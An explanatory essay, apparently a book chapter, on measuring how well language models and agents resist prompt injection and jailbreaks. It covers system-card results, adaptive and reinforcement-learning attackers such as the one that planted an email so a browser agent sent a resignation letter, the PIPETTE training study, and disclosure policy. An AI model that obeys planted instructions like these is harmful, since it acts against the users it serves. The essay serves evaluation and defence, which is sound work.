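Developers publish their own test results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes results on the benchmark built from successful Arena attacks. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Against Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, they succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

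Reporting the success rates for both one attempt and 15 is clearly more informative than reporting a single rate. These are still saved attacks, so the card's figure for 15 attempts measures persistence without learning. That figure is below the 3.0% the formula gives for 15 independent attempts with a 0.2% success rate each, as one would expect if the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios.

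The same card reports that no attack worked on Opus 5 as a browser agent in any of 129 scenarios, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests the problem may be nearly over for browsers. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successes in 129 fits a true rate of up to about 2.8%, which would be high for a product that reads millions of web pages. It also matters whether the attackers could have found a working attack with more time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

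OpenAI's published figures have been harder to use. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo, in which jailbreak success rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker had several turns, and notes that OpenAI's own card had no equivalent measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from October, does include a section on jailbreaks over several turns. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which is partly why the company trained GPT-Red.

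Outsiders have run adaptive tests on some models of the same generation. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian research institute AI4I, describes four families of automated jailbreak that the institute ran against Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. AI4I's summary of the results, *A red team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), reports that fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. An attacker model that revised its attempts in response to the answers succeeded on 11.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and at most 6.1% against Fable 5, usually within one or two revisions.

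FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and AI4I counted 702 harmful answers from the same model. These results are compatible because FAR.AI was looking for a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests, while AI4I tested each request separately and counted every harmful answer. Someone who wants help with one particular crime needs only a jailbreak that works for that request.

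Gray Swan's public tracker gives figures that don't depend on the developers' own cards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that within 15 attacks the testers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Differences that large would probably remain with a different attacker. It is much less certain that Argon's rate would stay as low as 2.3%, since Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign also had low rates against known attacks before the search attack.

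### What a defence paper must state

Nasr and colleagues think the best result a test can give is that a serious attempt to break the defence failed. They ask designers to spend time attacking their own defence by hand, since nobody knows its weak points better, and to release it in a form that other people can easily attack. They also want human red teamers to receive full details of the defences in place. If a defence withstands every automated attack, its designer should say so, but shouldn't then tune it to those attacks.

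Here are two invented claims about a filter for the catering assistant. According to the first, the filter blocks 99% of prompt injections. According to the second, three experienced testers read the filter's design, could see its verdicts, and had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. They broke 31 scenarios without the filter and 6 with it. The assistant completed 92% of ordinary requests without the filter and 89% with it, and a person checked every success.

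The first claim could be true of a filter that memorised a list. The second is detailed enough for a reader to dispute. The 95% interval for 6 out of 40 runs from about 6% to 30%, so the true rate could be about twice the observed 15%. A buyer whose attackers cannot see the filter's verdicts can treat the result as pessimistic, and one who expects attackers to make more than 200 tries can treat it as optimistic. The testers broke 31 scenarios without the filter, which shows they were skilled enough for their failures against it to be evidence that it works. Had they broken only 7 without it, their 6 successes with it would have shown almost nothing about the filter, and a paper reporting only the 6 would have hidden that.

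Some designs support a proof, which is a stronger claim than a measurement, and a paper should keep the two apart. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, a preprint, describes a system in which a fixed program outside the model decides which actions may happen, based on the channel a request arrived through and not on what the text says. Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text cannot trigger an action, provided that nobody has tampered with this program or with the labels on the channels. He can only measure how far untrusted text can still sway the wording of an answer. On a set of attacks held back from tuning, the system resisted 94% of the time, up from 27% without protection. Under adaptive attack it resisted 87% of the time, so the failure rate more than doubled, from 6% to 13%.

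Nasr and colleagues left out related defences in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the test scenarios. Their results are therefore no evidence against such designs. They object that these designs suit only some tasks and make an agent less useful. In the catering example, such a boundary would stop the rival's email from getting the assistant to mark the client's message as read, since the owner asked only for a summary. It would not guarantee that the summary mentions Friday's deadline. If she told the assistant to do whatever the client's email asks, the assistant would have to take its actions from the email, and the boundary would either block her request or leave the assistant open to attack again.

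## Keeping an evaluation current

Suppose the testers who broke 6 of 40 scenarios despite the filter save their attacks and replay them a year later. If none of the attacks works, the testers can't tell from the replay whether the filter improved or the developer trained the assistant on those specific attacks.

### How a test goes stale

Developers train their models to resist known attacks, so a fixed list of attacks becomes less effective over time. *AgentDyn* (2026), a set of simulated agent tasks that extends AgentDojo, tested three well-known kinds of planted instruction on GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they succeeded 0% to 5.0% of the time. Attacks that the researchers wrote by hand for each scenario did little better, at 2.1% to 5.6%. The researchers conclude that attacks now lag behind defences. But Nasr and colleagues' search attack usually succeeded against an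 undefended GPT-5 mini, so the rates may be low only because the attacks were old or weak.

A model can also learn to recognise an attack without learning what is wrong with the request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models on harmful requests, first in plain words and then disguised by known jailbreaks. Three of the models gave unsafe answers less often to the disguised requests. They may have refused because they recognised the jailbreaks, which wouldn't help against unfamiliar ones. The researchers say that judging errors, or models failing to understand the disguised requests, could also explain the result.

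Changes to the product can make an evaluation outdated too. If the catering assistant gains the power to pay invoices, a test of reading and marking mail will return the same score, although an attacker can now do far more damage. The test's software can also stop working. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to run the code for 211 papers on defending image classifiers and got it working for 46. Most of the failures came from outdated libraries and missing documentation.

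### Recurring competitions

Dziemian and colleagues planned the Arena as a quarterly event, with new scenarios and the latest models each time. Participants bring whatever methods are current, so the organisers don't have to know in advance what has changed. The first round offered $40,000 in prizes, or about $4.60 per successful attack, excluding the organisers' work and the cost of running the models.

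Success rates from different rounds aren't directly comparable because the scenarios change. A few skilled participants also strongly influence the results, so a model could look worse one quarter just because two good attackers had more free time. A model released the week after a round ends could be in use for months before the next round.

### Attackers trained against the current model

An automated attacker can start as soon as the target model exists. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that the company used against its Atlas browser agent, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for attacks that work. Before settling on an attack, it can test a draft in a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns the agent's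 actions and reasoning. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again.

In one case the attacker planted an email in a simulated inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI says some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. It trained a new version of the agent against the discovered attacks, concentrating on those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users.

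This approach keeps pace with the model, but it takes a lot of computing power and requires access that outsiders lack, including to the agent's hidden reasoning. A small firm building a product on someone else's model couldn't copy it. OpenAI gives no success rates before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much it helped. The company doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

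An attacker rewarded for success has little reason to look for a second method once it has found one that works.

### The PIPETTE experiment

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer trains a model on the output of such attackers. They compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, two language models that learn to write planted instructions by reinforcement learning. PISmith found more attacks, but training on them gave the weaker defence. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 tasks from AgentDyn. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and RL-Hammer 33.39%. The researchers repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B.

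They then retrained copies of each model on each collection in two ways. In imitation, the model learned to repeat what it had done when no attack was present. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. They tested every copy on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. One was static, and the other two, including a version of Nasr and colleagues' search, allowed about 250 revisions of the attack text per task. The table gives the number of tasks lost to whichever attack did best. Its last column is for a third tool, which the researchers built themselves.

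| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks found on Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Tasks lost after reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Tasks lost after imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Working attacks found on Llama 3.1 8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Tasks lost after reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Tasks lost after imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

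PISmith's attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one gap, 19 failed tasks against 11 (47.5% against 27.5%), is larger than one or two tasks. On Llama the two tools found almost the same number of attacks, so those rows barely test whether a larger collection helps. Even the large gap is uncertain, because all the copies faced the same 40 tasks and the strength of the evidence depends on how many failures overlap. An exact test gives p = 0.008 if the 19 tasks include all 11 of the others, and p = 0.20 if they include none. The researchers had picked tasks already known to be vulnerable, so 47.5% is not an estimate of how often the retrained model would fail across AgentDojo.

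He and colleagues partly blame repetition of a few working tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these are based on wording, not technique. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied its variety measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on another automated attacker, also notes that small edits can inflate scores on such measures. It adds that developers of leading models judge variety by inspection or use strategy lists they don't publish, so nobody can compare coverage between methods.

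#### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE tries to measure technique directly. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm condenses the descriptions into up to 32 recurring techniques. Another language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how fully the known techniques explain each new attack. The extra reward is

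success × (1 − explained)

where success is 1 or 0. A working attack that the known techniques explain completely earns nothing extra, and a failed attack earns nothing extra however original it is. The software rebuilds the list every 25 training steps, so a new technique soon stops counting as new.

The models trained on PIPETTE's attacks lost the fewest tasks in all four comparisons. PIPETTE also found the most attacks, so the results don't show that a large collection is harmful, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of variety and quantity. The researchers acknowledge that the three collections differ in size and in how the tools sampled their attacks.

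As further evidence, the researchers used the same scoring method to check how well each tool's techniques explained a separate family of attacks that none of the tools had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stopped rising early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. Nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement, and the researchers don't claim that poor coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences.

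The retraining method also mattered. Imitation gave the lowest counts in the table, but when it used the older tools' attacks, Llama's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40% to about 16%. He and colleagues therefore combined PIPETTE's attacks with a training method that teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Qwen3-4B then completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% before retraining. On three other models, attackers that could revise their text still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. Those attackers were small models, and attackers with a larger budget might succeed more often.

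For a test set, this suggests reporting how many distinct techniques it contains as well as how many attacks.

### Scenarios rebuilt from incidents

Testers can also take ideas from real attacks, as Irregular does and as bank testers do under TIBER-EU. OpenAI says that when it sees outside attackers use a technique, it can imitate that technique in the Atlas process.

Such scenarios can't be dismissed as far-fetched, since somebody has already tried the method. But building them takes skilled work, and the victim has to share what happened. Attackers may also have moved on by the time someone has noticed and explained an attack and testers have rebuilt it. Attacks that nobody noticed are left out. For the catering assistant, testers might hear about a crude fake invoice that an owner spotted, but not about the hidden instruction that made a summary leave something out.

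Testers could record when each incident occurred and when they added a scenario based on it to the test set. A typical lag of two months would mean the set was fairly current, while a lag of a year would make it closer to a history of attacks.

### Private test sets

Keeping the attacks secret helps an evaluation stay useful for longer, because it is harder for developers to train on them. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, withholds the attacks used in its jailbreak test. The test applies 12 jailbreaks to 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. MLCommons left one jailbreak out of the results because of a judging problem. Maple and colleagues publish the method, the categories of attack and the overall results, but not the specific attacks. They also withhold the prompts given to the automatic judges, because a developer could tune a model to satisfy a known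 judge without making it safer.

Across the eight models, 11.08% of answers to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of answers to the disguised ones. Readers can't check much of this themselves because MLCommons shares the full evidence only with authorised auditors. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the implementation of the attacks.

Keeping test prompts secret protects their wording better than the techniques behind them. MLCommons collects its jailbreaks from published research, practitioners and the public, so a developer who reads the same papers could train against the same techniques. Testing a model through its developer's service also sends the attacks to the developer, who may keep a record of them. Testers can avoid this by running open-weight models themselves, but most commercial products aren't open-weight.

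### Agents that attack published defences

Much of the work of refreshing a test is reading about a new defence and writing an attack for it. Carlini and colleagues measured how well language models could do this in the older field of image recognition. Their benchmark contains 75 defences, of which 51 are real research code and 24 are simplified versions from a training course. The agent has to get the defence running, make its gradients usable, and then write an attack, first in a simple version and then in a repeated one. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy by more than half.

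The best agent on real code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. It broke 13 of the 24 simplified defences, and an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. No model broke any of the 16 defences written with an old version of a popular library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. These results are from March 2025, and current models are far stronger, so the results are better read as a minimum.

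The benchmark can become outdated because researchers have published attacks on several of its defences, and a model may have been trained on them. Carlini and colleagues found that even giving the agent the published attack didn't significantly improve its results, but that may no longer hold for stronger models. Carlini's team suggests adding new defences as researchers publish them.

*Claudini* (2026) reports that, a year later, researchers gave agents, mostly running Claude Opus 4.6, a library of 33 published attack algorithms and asked them to write better ones. The best new algorithm broke MetaSecAlign, the hardened version of Llama, in 100% of 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. The agents had developed it on other models and for a different task. This is a notable improvement, since Nasr and colleagues had found gradient attacks unreliable on text. But success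 meant only making the model output one chosen word, which is easier than making an agent do something harmful.

The researchers want tests of this type to be the minimum standard for new defences. However, the algorithms need access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use them on most commercial models. Most of the progress also came from recombining and tuning existing methods, and the agents did much worse without the library. An agent of this kind would probably be good at showing that a new defence fails against known ideas, but poor at finding new ones.

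Software can also keep the library current. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published attack papers into running code. The strongest rebuilt attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on as many as eight of the ten models tested.

### A fixed set and a refreshed set

All of these remedies change the test, so its scores can't show a trend. If the assistant fails 12% of the time this year and 15% next year on different attacks, the assistant may have got worse or the attacks may have got better. A fixed test avoids that problem, but its scores improve as developers learn its contents.

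Testers can use two test sets. They freeze the first, including its judge and software, and run it on every release. A sudden rise in failures on this set means that an update has broken something. They build a new second set each year to estimate how well current attacks work. They also run the previous release on the new set so that they can compare results across years.

Here is an invented example for the catering assistant, with 200 attacks in each set. The 2026 set doubles as the fixed one.

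| Release | 2026 set (kept fixed) | 2027 set | 2028 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12% | 30% | not run |
| 2027 | 3% | 15% | 25% |
| 2028 | 1% | not run | 20% |

On the fixed set, failures fall from 12% to 1%, which looks like a twelvefold improvement. The results for each release on its own year's attacks rise from 12% to 15% to 20%, which looks like steady decline. The link explains the difference. On the 2027 attacks, the 2027 release fails half as often as the 2026 release (15% against 30%). On the 2028 attacks, the 2028 release fails four fifths as often as the 2027 release (20% against 25%). If the 2026 release scores 100, the later two score

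100 × 15/30 = 50

50 × 20/25 = 40

The assistant has become about two and a half times as resistant, far less than the fixed set suggests. The attacks have improved faster than the assistant, so the caterer is at greater risk in 2028 than in 2026. The 20% is the relevant figure for her, and the 40 is the relevant one for an engineer who wants to know whether the defences are improving.

The linked score is less precise than it looks. If each run is independent, the 95% interval is about 34 to 74 for the 50 and about 23 to 68 for the 40. Each link adds more error. Using the same attacks on both releases should narrow the intervals somewhat, because an attack that is hard for one release tends to be hard for the other. The calculation also assumes that a halving on one year's attacks means the same as a halving on another's. This is doubtful, because the 2027 release is four times as good as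 its predecessor on one set and twice as good on the other.

Testers should spend equal effort writing new attacks against the old and new releases, which roughly doubles the work. If they write the 2027 attacks only against the 2027 release, they will find its particular weaknesses and miss those of the older one, and the comparison will understate the improvement. They also need access to the old release. Its developer can keep a copy, but outside testers lose access when the developer withdraws it, unless the model is open-weight.

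Testers can check whether the test itself has changed by rerunning the old release on the fixed set of attacks. If the same release failed 12% of the time in 2026 and fails 22% of the time in 2027, something in the test has changed, perhaps the judge, and they should find out what before they publish a trend.

### How much depends on the tester

The quality of an updated test depends on the people or programs that update it. *APEX* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents, gives an example. The researchers tried an automated adaptive attack on AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model, and it hardly improved on the original attacks. They left this setting out of their adaptive results because it put so little pressure on the defence, and noted that a different attack might do better. If they had included it, readers could have thought the defence was strong when the attack was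 weak.

Static tests also depend on the skill of whoever wrote the attacks, possibly years earlier. In an adaptive test, the attacker's results on an unprotected system help to show whether the attacker is too weak. In the PIPETTE study, the search attack broke 37 of 40 tasks on the unprotected GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 4 after retraining. On Llama it broke 7 before retraining and 1 after, which is much weaker evidence that the retraining helped.

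Linking removes part of the problem. When one team attacks both the old and the new release in the same month, its skill affects both rates, and much of that effect cancels out of the ratio. The raw 20% still depends on the team's skill and would be higher with better attackers. To make that figure more meaningful, testers should use several independent teams and report the best result, since a real attacker needs only one method that works.

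### Who gets to see the attacks

Publishing new attacks can help attackers. MLCommons treats publication as irreversible, and Maple and colleagues ask whether a release would merely document a weakness or materially reduce the effort needed to exploit it. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, because a developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Publication also makes the test outdated, because developers can train their models on the published attacks.

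The Claudini researchers took the opposite course and released all their attacks and code. They could be defended on the grounds that designers of defences need strong attacks to test against, and that secrecy offers little protection if an agent can rebuild the methods from published work. This argument is fairly convincing for algorithms that mostly recombine known ideas, but less so for a ready-made text that works on a product in current use, because copying it takes no skill.

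Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the UK and US government institutes everything. They published the scenarios and judging software, but only 95 of the successful attacks, all of which had worked on an open model (Qwen) and failed on every closed one. Outsiders can therefore check much of the test without the dangerous attacks. For example, neutral text exposed the faulty checker in the fake FedEx scenario, so finding that mistake didn't require a working attack.

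Developers can still tune their models against an open judge, which is why MLCommons withholds parts of its own. Testers who replace their test set every year could instead publish each old set once its replacement is in use and the affected developers have had time to respond. Outsiders could then check old scores in full. Attacks that still work would need a longer delay, and some, such as those that elicit help with weapons, may never be safe to publish.
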